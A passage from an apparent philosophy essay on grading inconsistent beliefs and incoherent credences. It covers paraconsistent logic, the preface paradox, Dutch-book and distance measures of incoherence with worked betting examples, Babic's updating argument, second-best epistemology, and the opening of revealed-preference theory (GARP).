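Another way to deal with explosion is to change the logic. A paraconsistent logic is one that isn't explosive, so it must block a step in the argument about the museum. One such logic, which Hunter and Konieczny use for their measure of basic facts, allows a statement to be both true and false. Suppose "the museum is open" is both. Then "the museum is open or pigs can fly" is true, because its first half is true. "The museum isn't open" is also true. But "pigs can fly" can still be false and not true, so line 3 no longer follows.

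Losing steps like line 3 is a serious drawback, because people rely on them all the time. If the keys are in the coat or on the table, and they aren't in the coat, they must be on the table. The version that Hunter and Konieczny use recovers most of this reasoning by considering only situations with no more contradictory facts than the premises require. There is no contradiction about the keys, so the conclusion about the table follows as usual. A simpler approach is to keep classical logic but draw conclusions only from consistent subsets of the premises.

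In a paraconsistent logic, two inconsistent sets of beliefs need not have the same consequences. An encyclopedia that gives two dates for a battle is inconsistent, but it can still be a good source on rivers, and a second contradiction can make it worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* notes that a theory can be inconsistent without being absurd, and that its inconsistency may be worth repairing or studying further. A paraconsistent logic doesn't by itself measure how bad a contradiction is, but it allows a measure that depends on the set's consequences.

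### Thinkers who draw only some conclusions

People with contradictory beliefs rarely conclude from them that pigs can fly, whichever logic is correct. *Paraconsistency*, an introduction to the field, remarks that telling such a person she is committed to believing everything would be unproductive in most debates.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), Cherniak argues that a believer has to remove some of the inconsistencies that arise in their beliefs and make some of the useful inferences, but not all of them. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph. Watson throws a smoke bomb and shouts "fire", and the owner runs to rescue the picture while Holmes watches. Holmes can predict this because he assumes that she will act sensibly on her beliefs. Such predictions would be impossible if believers could hold unlimited contradictions and never draw a conclusion.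 But no human would qualify as a believer if perfect consistency were required.

He thinks the ideal often fits real people about as well as phlogiston theory, a discarded account of burning, fits real gases, and that people don't approximate it the way real gases approximate an ideal gas. A creature that met the ideal would find most of mathematics trivial, and even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy would fall short of it. Trying to meet the ideal would also be irrational, because checking beliefs takes time that a person may need for more urgent things, such as staying alive.

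Cherniak treats some failures as worse than others. Take a man who knows that his trumpet-playing angers the landlord. If he is thinking about both this and the fact that he is playing, he has little excuse for not expecting trouble. The failure is less serious if he hasn't put the two thoughts together, or if the inference is hard. Contradictions survive for similar reasons. Either the conflict between the beliefs is hard to see, or the person recalls them in different situations and never compares them.

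Keeping beliefs apart explains why people with contradictory beliefs don't go on to infer every possible claim, but it can be dangerous in other ways. Imagine a nurse who recalls on the ward that a patient is allergic to penicillin, but recalls at the pharmacy that he has no allergies. She will never derive anything absurd from these beliefs, but she may give him penicillin and kill him. Drawing fewer conclusions is not a virtue either. In another of Cherniak's examples, someone below a dam believes that the dam will break if it rains and that it is raining, but never concludes that it will break. If we judged reasoning by counting the contradictions a person derives, this person would seem to reason well.

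Cherniak's minimum is a vague lower limit on how well someone must reason to have beliefs, so it is not a scale either. His higher standard is to make every sound inference that is both feasible and apparently useful, but a person either meets it or fails it.

### Should the author become consistent?

The author's contradiction is obvious and she knows about it, so limited time and memory don't explain it. The philosopher David Christensen argues that consistency isn't even an ideal for beliefs like hers. Talbott (2005), reviewing Christensen's book *Putting Logic in its Place*, retells his example of Professor X, who admits that two rival historians are more careful than he is and expects their new books to contain errors. A society offers a large prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. If Professor X had to be consistent and believe everything that follows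 from his beliefs, he would have to expect to win. He might then turn down a good deal on a used car because he expected to afford his dream car soon.

Our author would be mistaken to give up just one of the claims, although that looks like a smaller change and, going by the count of deletions in the table, would be enough. If she drops the fortieth claim, the other 98 and the preface together entail that the fortieth is false, even though she is 97% confident that it's true. She would have to drop 23 claims before it became more likely than not that at least one of them was false. So she has no good reason to adopt any of the consistent sets that differ from hers by only one statement.

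Christensen wants credences to be coherent instead. The author meets that standard, because a credence of 0.97 in each claim is compatible with a credence of 0.95 that at least one is wrong.

Talbott objects that Christensen's argument also counts against coherence. A psychologist who knows how often people misjudge probabilities, even those trained in statistics, would be foolish to insist that his own credences were perfectly coherent. Talbott also raises Savage's problem about remote digits of π, and suggests that a theory might require people to respect only the short, simple consequences of the probability laws.

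He is right that we can't be fully coherent, but I think the two cases differ. If someone showed the psychologist which of his credences conflicted, he would have a reason to change them. The author already knows which statements conflict, and she still has no reason to give any of them up.

Not every contradiction can be excused this way. The author may be right about 99 of her 100 statements, but someone who believes both "p" and "not p" is always right about exactly one of the two. *Epistemic inconsistency and categorical coherence* credits Easwaran and Fitelson (2015) with showing that some kinds of inconsistency make a set of beliefs irrational to hold.

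Knight's level measures how consistent a set of sentences is, and Parikh's proof lengths measure how hard it is to reach the bad consequences, but neither measures how well a person reasons. Suppose a second author has written the same 99 claims and the same preface, but combines the claims, concludes that the prize is hers and borrows money against it. Both authors started with the same sentences, so they get the same 0.99 and need equally long proofs to derive a contradiction. But only the second has reasoned badly, and we have to look at the conclusions she drew to see that.

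## A forecaster whose probabilities do not add up

Talbott is surely right that people can't be fully coherent. Epistemologists such as Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga have gone further, arguing that a standard so far beyond us is either irrelevant or implausible. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an ideal can matter even if nobody can reach it, but only if we can rank imperfect states by how closely they approximate it. He compared coherence to a machinist's drawing of a perfect cylinder. No lathe can produce a perfect cylinder, but some parts come closer than others, and the closer ones work better in the machine.

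A machinist knows how to measure roundness and why a rounder part is better. For credences, we likewise need a way to measure incoherence and a reason why less of it is better. Zynda ranked incoherent credences as more or less coherent. Others have since assigned each set of credences a numerical degree of incoherence. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares several of these measures.

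Suppose a football forecaster has credence 0.4 in each of a home win, a draw and an away win. Exactly one of these will happen, so her credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

### What a bookmaker can win from her

A bookmaker can sell her a 40-cent ticket on each of the three results, which pays $1 if that result occurs. She spends $1.20, gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever happens. As with any Dutch book, the loss measures her incoherence only if something limits the size of the bets.

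The statisticians Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treated each bet as an investment and divided the sure loss by the amount invested. On each ticket the forecaster puts up 40 cents. The bookmaker puts up the other 60, since he may have to pay out $1 and has received only 40 cents. The two amounts together are the stake, here $1. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe six measures that come out of this approach. We can limit what she puts up, what he puts up or the stake, and the limit can apply to all the tickets together or to each one separately. With a limit of $1, the most he can be sure of winning from our forecaster is:

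| Amount limited to $1 | All tickets together | Each ticket |
|---|---|---|
| What she puts up | 16.7 cents | 50 cents |
| What the bookmaker puts up | 11.1 cents | 33.3 cents |
| The stake | 6.7 cents | 20 cents |

All six numbers would be zero if she were coherent, but they don't always rank people the same way. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, compare credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in three exclusive outcomes with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 1.5. If we limit the total that the bookmaker puts up, he can make a sure profit of one third of that total on the first set and three sevenths on the second. With the second set, he doesn't sell a ticket on the third outcome, because it would tie up 80 cents of his money and bring in only 20. If we limit the total stake instead, both sets lead to a sure loss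 of one sixth of that stake.

De Bona and Staffel prefer to limit the stake, partly because the alternatives have trouble with statements that are certain to be true. Suppose someone has credence 0.99 in such a statement, and the bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on it from her for 99 cents. She puts up one cent and is sure to lose it, which is 100% of her investment. A person with credence 0.01 in the same statement also loses 100%. As percentages of the stake, their losses are 1% and 99%, which seems much more reasonable.

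### Why the loss equals a distance

We can also ask, without considering bets, how much the forecaster would have to change her credences. The three credences must fall by a total of 0.20. The obvious repair is to lower each to 1/3, a correction of 0.067. This keeps the largest correction as small as possible, because at least one credence must fall by at least a third of the 0.20.

In the bottom row of the table, the largest correction, 0.067, equals her sure loss when the total stake is $1, and the summed correction, 0.20, equals her sure loss when each stake is at most $1. The numbers match because measures of inconsistency based on distance coincide with those based on Dutch books, as De Bona and Finger (2015) showed in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. Their result connected the work of AI researchers, who had been measuring conflicts in databases of probabilities, with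 that of philosophers, who had separately been measuring how badly a bookmaker could exploit someone.

To see why they coincide, we can imagine a spectator whose credence in each result is 1/3. She values each ticket at 33.3 cents, so she thinks the 40-cent price is 6.7 cents too high. If the bookmaker can stake $1 in total, she expects him to make at most 6.7 cents, however he divides the dollar between tickets. Her expectation is an average of his profits across the possible results, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. So his guaranteed profit can't be more than 6.7 cents. He can guarantee that amount by staking a third of a dollar on each result.

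The same argument works for any credences. Write *q* for the forecaster's credences, *p* for the spectator's and *s* for the bookmaker's stakes, with a negative stake where he buys a ticket instead of selling it. The spectator expects him to make

$$\sum_i s_i\,(q_i - p_i)$$

If the sizes of his stakes add up to at most 1, he can do no better by her lights than to put everything on the ticket with the largest gap between *q* and *p*. If each stake can be as large as 1, he should bet the full amount on every ticket with a gap, and she expects him to make the sum of the gaps. Every coherent spectator sets a ceiling on his guaranteed profit in this way, and the one closest to the forecaster sets the lowest. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, implies that the bookmaker can always reach the lowest ceiling. Therefore

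$$\text{sure loss, total stake at most } 1 \;=\; \min_{p}\,\max_i |q_i - p_i|$$

$$\text{sure loss, each stake at most } 1 \;=\; \min_{p}\,\sum_i |q_i - p_i|$$

where *p* ranges over all coherent credences. The calculation needs nothing but the credences, so it applies equally well to a committee or to a language model.

De Bona and Finger also concluded that minimal inconsistent subsets, which help to measure conflicts between plain sentences, are unsuitable for probabilities. For example, any two of our forecaster's credences could belong to a coherent person, but all three together could not, so she has one minimal inconsistent subset. If she lowered all three to 0.34, they would add up to only 1.02, but she would still have one.

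### Two forecasters in opposite orders

Two more forecasters, A and B, have opinions about which of four players will win a chess tournament and whether it will rain during the final.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in each of the four players | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Credence in rain | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Credence in no rain | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Largest correction needed | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Summed correction needed | 0.20 | 0.12 |

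A is incoherent only about the players, and B only about the rain. B is further from coherence if we measure by the largest correction, but A is further if we add the corrections up. The same problem arose with Ana's and Ben's pairs of credences, but here each measure equals the amount a bookmaker can win. A bookmaker who can stake up to $1 on every ticket will win 20 cents from A and 12 from B. A bookmaker who can stake only $1 in total will win 5 cents from A and 6 from B, because he has to spread it over four tickets for A but only two for B.

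De Bona and Staffel favour the limit on each ticket, and so the summed correction, because it reflects incoherence anywhere in a person's credences. The largest correction reflects only the worst incoherence. Suppose B also had credences of 0.56 in both "yes" and "no" on ten further questions. Her largest correction would still be 0.06, but her summed correction would rise from 0.12 to 1.32. Knight's level had the same weakness with ten unrelated contradictions.

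The summed correction has its own drawback because it tends to grow with the number of things a person has opinions about. Someone whose credences in "yes" and "no" add up to 1.001 on each of a thousand separate questions needs a summed correction of 1, the same as someone who is certain both that it will rain and that it won't. Dividing by the number of credences would fix this, but then the second person could improve his score by forming coherent opinions on unrelated subjects.

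The choice of measure also affects which new credences an incoherent person should adopt. Suppose the football forecaster is asked how likely the home team is to avoid defeat, which covers a home win and a draw. De Bona and Staffel suggest that a new credence should at least not make her more incoherent, and they report that some such credence is always available on the summed measure. In her case, that measure allows anything from 0.6, which is 1 minus her credence in an away win, to 0.8, the sum of her credences in a home win and a draw. But on the largest-correction measure, 0.8 makes her more incoherent, raising her score from 0.067 to 0.1. The bookmaker can now make his 20 cents with two tickets instead of three, by selling her one on avoiding defeat and one on an away win.

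Babic argues that even when a measure clearly ranks one person as more coherent than another, learning from evidence can reverse the ranking.

### More accurate and harder to exploit

Measuring the distance from coherence doesn't explain why a smaller distance is better. Julia Staffel, who wrote the paper with De Bona, addresses that question in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). Jackson's review of the book, *Settling the Unsettled*, illustrates the issue by contrasting a dream job, where being the second-best candidate brings no benefit, with a foreign language, where every bit of progress is useful. Staffel argues that coherence is like the language because partial progress has value.

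She looks for something valuable that only perfectly coherent people have in full, shows that it comes in degrees, and then chooses a measure of distance from coherence that tracks it. She thinks credences have two functions, to represent the world and to guide action. She uses accuracy as the value for the first and protection from Dutch books for the second.

The football forecaster gains on both counts by moving towards 1/3 each. At present her summed Brier score is 0.680 whichever result occurs:

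$$(1-0.4)^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.680$$

With credences of 1/3 each, her score would be 0.667, again whichever result occurs. If she moves only halfway, to 0.367 each, her score is 0.670 and her sure loss on a total stake of $1 falls from 6.7 cents to 3.3. Moving halfway therefore removes half of her sure loss and three quarters of the avoidable inaccuracy.

The difference between 0.680 and 0.667 is the most accuracy the forecaster could gain for certain. Under the Brier score, a coherent person expects her own credences to score better than any others. Our spectator, with credences of 1/3, therefore expects no one to beat her, and she expects the forecaster to do worse than her by 0.0133. So no alternative can be guaranteed to improve on the forecaster's score by more than that. This number is also the sum of the forecaster's squared corrections, 3 × 0.067², which is the squared distance between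 her credences and the corrected ones. The same calculation gives 0.0100 for A and 0.0072 for B.

Staffel and De Bona proved that, given a suitable measure of accuracy, an incoherent person can always become more accurate and less exploitable at the same time. With the Brier score, she should move her credences in a straight line towards the coherent credences that minimize the sum of squared changes. Each step makes her more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be, and reduces what a bookmaker can take from her.

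Which coherent credences a forecaster moves toward affects her accuracy much more than her sure loss to a bookmaker. Moving halfway to any coherent credences removes at least half of that loss. Suppose the football forecaster adopts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. These are coherent, so she can't lose to a Dutch book, and the summed correction is 0.20, the smallest possible. But if the away team wins, her Brier score will be 0.96, much worse than the 0.680 she would have had with her original credences.

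The theorem compares a person's probabilities with better ones she could have had. It does not show that the more coherent of two people is more accurate. The astrologer was perfectly coherent and could still score far worse than his slightly incoherent colleague. The squared distance measures the inaccuracy that a person could have avoided without knowing anything about football. It is natural to judge her more harshly the more inaccuracy she could have avoided, but that principle does not follow from the theorem.

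### A coin with a known bias

Staffel's choice of Dutch books as the measure of practical value has met more resistance. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is correctly 0.2, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them would lower his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands, and would end his exposure to Dutch books. But it would be silly, since he knows that the right credences are 0.2 and 0.8.

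Konek shows that the move can also lead to worse decisions. Joshua has a choice between two bets:

| | Heads | Tails | Average, given the real chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious bet | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Bold bet | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

The bold bet is better if the probability of heads is below 1/3. If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he now chooses correctly. As his credences in heads and tails move towards 0.5 each, a bookmaker can win less and less from him, but his credence in heads passes 1/3 and he switches to the cautious bet. Deciding by his credence in tails would not help, because it would have to exceed 2/3 for him to choose the bold bet, and it stops at 0.5.

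Going halfway to 0.2 and 0.8 would reduce his sure loss by as much as going halfway to 0.5 and 0.5. But given the real chances, his expected Brier score would be 0.41 instead of 0.545. Konek compares coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 with slightly incoherent credences of 0.2 and 0.794. The incoherent pair never leads to worse choices on average between two bets on this coin, and sometimes leads to better ones.

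Staffel has a partial defence. She recommends the direct route only for someone with no other information about what to change, and Joshua has plenty. She also says that her theory evaluates people from the outside and doesn't tell them how to reason. Jackson finds this disappointing in a book about thinkers who fall short of the ideal and would presumably like some advice. Even with this defence, the size of a Dutch-book loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. As Konek notes, a conspiracy theorist can be just as safe from Dutch books as an excellent forecaster, even though his credences guide action much less well.

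Konek's remedy keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces the measure. He considers every possible choice between two options whose payoffs depend on whether a given statement is true, and averages how far the option a person would pick based on their credence falls short of the better one. The weights in the average can reflect how likely the person is to face each choice. As with the Brier score, coherent people expect their own credences to score best. So for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are sure to guide action better by this standard.

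One step towards coherence can then be guaranteed to improve both accuracy and guidance, but only if the scores that measure them are similar enough. Konek gives an example where they differ too much. Someone has credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, and the two scores are the well-known logarithmic and spherical scores. Any step that is sure to improve one score may then worsen the other. Konek has no full argument that a person's two scores must be similar, and his proof covers only a single claim and its negation. So the case for gradual improvement is strong for accuracy, but for guiding action it still depends on assumptions that need defending.

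### Statements that logic already settles

The football forecaster can fix her credences by dividing each of them by 1.2. Other kinds of incoherence are much harder to remove. The probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, however long and complicated, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. Jackson discusses two logic students who look at an unfamiliar formula that is in fact a logical truth, though neither can tell. One has credence 0.5 in it, while the other jumps to credence 1. Most people would call the cautious student rational and the guesser irrational. Yet both distances put the guesser closer to coherence, because the cautious student's credence needs a correction of 0.5 and the guesser's needs none. The cautious student is over seven times as incoherent as the football forecaster when measured by the largest correction.

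Staffel answers that each student is rational in one sense. The guesser has the right credence in the formula, which is 1, but doesn't hold it for a good reason. The cautious student reasons well but ends up with the wrong credence. Jackson has two doubts about this. Philosophers usually think that a person can hold an attitude rationally only if it is a rational attitude to hold, and the cautious student would be an exception. Staffel's answer also implies that everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including ones that a person could never work out even with unlimited time. Jackson suspects that what our evidence supports depends at least partly on what we are able to recognize in it.

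In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) return to Savage's problem about remote digits of π. They ask how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing, and they propose using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

Much would depend on the rate. Suppose nobody has yet computed a certain digit of π. The sensible thing is to have credence 0.1 in each of the ten possibilities. But mathematics already settles the digit, so the only coherent credences are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other nine. Three people who know equally little might compare as follows:

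| Credence in each of the ten digits | Largest correction | Summed correction | Sum of squared corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The person who gives every digit a credence of 0.5 does best of the three on the largest correction, although those credences add up to 5. The person who is certain that the digit is none of the ten does best on the summed correction. The sensible person does best only on the squared corrections, because here they equal the Brier score, which rewards spreading credence evenly over possibilities one can't tell apart. Even so, her total of 0.9 is nearly seventy times the football forecaster's 0.0133, although she has made no mistake that she could have found without computing the digit.

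## Two incoherent forecasters who learn from a coin toss

The measures in the last section describe a person's credences at one moment, but people keep learning. Suppose two people learn the same fact and both revise their credences diligently. If one of them was closer to coherence beforehand, we would expect her to be at least as close as the other afterwards. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, calls this requirement comparative consistency and argues that degrees of incoherence violate it.

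He wants the requirement because judgments of rationality, unlike accuracy scores, shouldn't depend on luck. If how a coin lands can change which of two people is more coherent, he doubts that ranking them by coherence also ranks them by rationality.

### One toss reverses the ranking

His example is a coin whose chance of landing tails, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1. With so many possibilities, a person's credences form a curve, and the area under the curve between two values is her credence that θ lies between them. A coherent person's curve has a total area of 1. Babic's two agents, whom we can call Nora and Hugo, have these curves:

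$$p_{\text{Nora}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{1-\theta} \qquad p_{\text{Hugo}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

Nora's curve climbs without limit as θ approaches 1, so she strongly suspects a bias towards tails. Hugo's climbs at both ends, so he suspects a bias but has no idea which way. The area under Hugo's curve is π, so dividing the curve by π brings the area to 1. The area under Nora's is infinite, and stays infinite whatever number she divides by. Hugo is therefore closer to coherence on any plausible measure.

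They toss the coin once. Bayes' rule would have them multiply their credence in each value of θ by the probability it gave to the result, and then divide everything by the new total so that the area is 1. Babic has them do only the multiplication, by θ after tails and by 1 − θ after heads. The total areas are:

| | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | infinite | infinite | 1 |
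| Hugo | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

After heads, the multiplication cancels Nora's 1/(1 − θ) and leaves a flat line at height 1, so she is now perfectly coherent, while Hugo is not. After tails, she is as incoherent as before, even though both forecasters reason the same way in either case.

### The missing division

If Hugo also did the division, he would be coherent however the coin landed. Nora could then match him after heads but never be more coherent than he is, so the reversal depends on Hugo skipping the division.

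Babic has reasons for leaving out the division. It would remove Hugo's incoherence with the first piece of evidence, leaving nothing to rank. It also wouldn't change Hugo's prediction about the next toss, which depends only on the shape of the curve. Nora couldn't meet a requirement to become coherent before learning anything, because her curve has infinite area. Statisticians often start from such curves, known as improper priors, and get usable results once some data have come in. Babic also claims, mistakenly, that a curve with finite area on one scale often has infinite area on another. In fact, a change of scale preserves the total area. His example is a flat curve over the logarithm of the odds, which runs from minus infinity to infinity, so the curve's area was already infinite.

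Leaving out the division can also make a coherent person incoherent. Suppose Iris starts with a flat curve of area 1. After one toss her area is 0.5, whichever way the coin lands, so after heads she is less coherent than Nora. Babic grants this, but replies that someone who cares only about full coherence can do the division without losing anything she values. That is true, but Iris's case suggests that the areas are a poor guide to anyone's rationality. Each toss shrinks every finite area, because a longer sequence of results is less probable. Babic says that Nora stays more coherent than Hugo after any run of heads, but after two heads her area is 0.5 and his is 1.18, so his is closer to 1 again.

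De Bona and Staffel show that skipping the division can also cost a coherent person money. Suppose a woman has credence 0.4 that a parcel will arrive today with the vase inside broken and 0.4 that it will arrive with the vase intact, so her credence that it will arrive is 0.8. When it arrives, her credence that the vase is broken should become 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If she plans to leave it at 0.4, a bookmaker can sell her two tickets this morning. One costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a broken vase arrives. The other costs 8 cents and pays 40 cents if nothing arrives. If nothing arrives, she has paid 48 cents and gets 40 back, so she loses 8 cents. If the parcel arrives, the bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on a broken vase from her for 40 cents, which cancels the first ticket and again leaves her with a loss of 8 cents.

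Bayes' rule is defined only for coherent credences. Suppose the woman's credence in an arrival is 0.9, and in no arrival 0.1, but she still has only 0.4 for each state of the vase. The missing 0.1 could belong to either. De Bona and Staffel propose that her plan for revising her credences should at least not increase her sure loss, which is already 10 cents if each stake is at most $1. Any planned credence from 4/9 to 5/9 that the vase is broken meets this condition, while a plan to adopt 0.3 would raise the loss to 23 cents. They don't treat this as a strict requirement, since she may discover where her mistake lies and have good reason to fix it differently. Other measures of incoherence lead to other plans, one of which amounts to rescaling her credences first and then applying Bayes' rule. So Babic's agents neither follow nor break a settled rule for incoherent people.

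Rankings can reverse even without his unusual updating. In the last section, the first chess forecaster's credences about the players needed corrections totaling 0.20, and the second's credences about rain needed corrections totaling 0.12. Once both learn who won, the first is coherent and the second still needs corrections of 0.12, so their ranking reverses. It would not have reversed if they had learned whether it rained instead. This reversal also violates comparative consistency, but it seems harmless. The first forecaster has been told the answer to the question she was confused about, and nobody would say that she now reasons better.

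The natural response is that a degree of incoherence describes someone's credences at a particular time. Babic anticipates this and answers that our present credences already commit us to certain credences if the coin lands heads and others if it lands tails. But nearly everyone is committed to being coherent about a question once they know the answer, so such commitments are little evidence of how well someone is thinking now.

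### Coherent and wrong

Suppose a second football forecaster has credence 1 in a home win and 0 in both a draw and an away win. She is perfectly coherent. If the match is drawn, her summed Brier score is 2.0, the worst a coherent person can get, while the incoherent forecaster with 0.4 in each result scores 0.68.

The incoherent forecaster would also be unwise to move towards her. Halfway there, at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the incoherent forecaster's credences add up to 1.1 instead of 1.2, but her score after a draw worsens from 0.68 to 1.17. The guarantee of greater accuracy covers the direct route to 1/3 each, and not much else. Coherent credences are certain to beat her original ones only if all three lie between about 0.327 and 0.347. Any others will do no better than her original ones after at least one of the results. She may still have good reason to choose them if she knows something about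 the teams, but then the improvement comes from that knowledge.

### The theory of the second best

Economists have a general result about partial success of this kind. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition of an optimum can't be met, it may be a mistake to keep meeting the others. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) gives the example of a cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate and so shouldn't follow the rest of her chocolate cake recipe. Lancaster's illustration was an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change and a monopoly that the government regulates. Ideally, every price would equal the cost of producing one more unit. But since the first monopoly charges more than that, the best price for the regulated one is generally above that cost too.

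The same thing can happen in reasoning. The traveller on the empty platform should have raised her credence that the train was cancelled from 0.2 to 0.71, because an empty platform is ten times as likely if the train is cancelled as if it is running. Suppose she ignores how rare cancellations are and starts from 0.5, and also treats the empty platform as only three times as likely. Her two mistakes nearly cancel out, and she ends up at 0.75. Correcting only one of them would take her further from 0.71. She would get 0.43 if she corrected only her starting point, and 0.91 if she corrected only the weight of the evidence.

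In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) surveys several uses philosophers have made of the idea. Egan argued that people with imperfect ways of forming beliefs needn't combine everything they reliably learn into a single body of belief that guides all they do. Lawson argued that it can be better to limit how much legal knowledge one accumulates. Daoust and DiPaolo have suggested that second-best problems can lead people to violate norms of coherence.

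Daoust points out that some of these arguments borrow the economists' conclusion without fitting their theorem. The theorem needs a quantity to maximize or minimize, a limit on the available combinations, and at least three continuous variables that have to be optimized together. Coherence as a pass-or-fail rule isn't a continuous variable, but Staffel's distances are. So Daoust imagines Anna, who knows that two statements are independent and that the chance of both being true is 0.5. Her credences *a* and *b* in them should multiply to 0.5, and *b* and her credence *c* in the second statement's negation should add up to 1. Her distance from the ideal is

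$$(ab - 0.5)^2 + (b + c - 1)^2$$

A bias limits the combinations of credences she can have, but she can still reach a distance of zero with credences of 0.772, 0.648 and 0.352. Daoust then adds an obstacle that rules out this combination. The closest she can now get is a distance of about 0.02, with credences of 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235. These violate an equation that holds at the ideal, even though she could still have satisfied it.

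This is a real case of second best, but it's no argument against getting closer to coherence. Anna's new credences are the closest she can get on Daoust's own measure, and she gives up only one of the equations that described the optimum. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise asks whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that we shouldn't get as close to an ideal as we can. Their theorem is a reason not to try to satisfy the conditions for an ideal one at a time. Whether a shorter distance is better depends on what the distance measures, and the traveller's second mistake helped only because we judged her by her final credence.

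Anna's case is also easy partly because a coherent person could know everything she knows. Daoust notes in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that this isn't always true. For instance, a person may have good evidence that her own credences are incoherent, and no coherent person could know that about herself. It is then unclear which ideal credences to compare hers with.

### Better guides to action

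Konek thinks Joshua's choice between two bets shows that Staffel's argument needs repair if it is to establish that lower incoherence makes credences better guides to action. Instead of losses to a bookmaker, he measures a person's average shortfall across choices between two options.

Every such choice has a threshold, *q*, the credence at which the better option changes. It was 1/3 for Joshua's two bets, and it may be close to 0 for someone deciding whether to insure against a rare disaster. If a statement is true, a person with credence *x* in it chooses wrongly whenever the threshold is above *x*. Her average shortfall is then

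$$\int_x^1 (1-q)\, m(q)\, dq$$

where *m*(*q*) is the weight given to choices with that threshold. If *m* is 2 everywhere, the result is (1 − *x*)², which is just the Brier score for a true statement. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5, so it suits someone who often has to decide about remote dangers.

So if every threshold is equally likely and we measure accuracy with the Brier score, the two kinds of value are the same, and the direct route to coherence improves both. Joshua could still choose worse because the guarantee covers the average over all thresholds, and his bets had only one. The guarantee still holds if the two scores differ somewhat, by an amount that depends on the person's credences. In Konek's example of 0.9 and 0.2, the ratio of the two scores' weights at 0.9 can be up to 2.25 times the ratio at 0.2, or the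 reverse. The logarithmic and spherical scores slightly exceed this limit, at 2.35, but the Brier score paired with either of them is within it.

Konek prefers to let *m* weight each kind of choice by how likely a person is to face it. He rejects weighting choices by how much she cares about them as wishful thinking, since caring about a choice doesn't make her any more likely to face it. But the probabilities change with her situation, so a step that is sure to improve both accuracy and guidance now may no longer be sure to do so when her situation changes. Konek admits that this may make the argument brittle.

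He leaves out more complicated bets because incoherent credences don't give them a definite value. The football forecaster should value a bet that pays $10 whatever the result at exactly $10. But if she multiplies each payment by her credence and adds up the three products, she gets $12.

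## Shoppers whose choices fit no single set of preferences

The bookmaker could exploit the football forecaster because he knew her credences. Economists who study shoppers usually see only prices and purchases, and infer the shopper's preferences from them, an approach called revealed preference. It gives them a test of whether someone's choices fit any stable preferences, and several ways to grade the people who fail it.

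### What two purchases reveal

Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two goods and two purchases. Let the goods be apples and pears, and suppose a shopper has €1 to spend on them each week:

| | Apples, per kilo | Pears, per kilo | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €0.50 | €1.00 | 0.4 kg of apples and 0.8 kg of pears | €0.50 |
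| Week 2 | €1.00 | €0.50 | 1 kg of apples | €0.80 |

In week 1 she could have bought the kilo of apples for 50 cents and spent the other 50 cents on more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer the mixed basket to the apples. In week 2 she could have bought the mixed basket for 80 cents and spent the other 20 cents on more fruit. By the same reasoning, she must prefer the apples to the mixed basket, so no single ranking from best to worst fits both weeks.

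Longer cycles are possible too, as with the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles of any length. Write *x*ₜ for the basket she buys at prices *p*ₜ, and *p*ₜ · *x* for the cost of a basket *x* at those prices. Her choice directly reveals that she likes *x*ₜ at least as much as *x*ₛ if *x*ₛ would have cost no more at the time. Several such comparisons can form a chain. GARP requires that whenever a comparison or a chain leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ,

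$$p_s \cdot x_t \;\ge\; p_s \cdot x_s$$

When she bought *x*ₛ, the basket she likes at least as much must not have been cheaper. It may have cost exactly the same, because if two baskets cost the same on both occasions and she buys one and then the other, she may like them equally.

Anyone who always buys the best basket she can afford satisfies GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that makes every purchase the best one affordable, and it can be continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, extra fruit adds less and less). To find one, we look for a utility level *u*ₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra euro at that point, such that for every pair of purchases

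$$u_s - u_t \;\le\; \lambda_t \; p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

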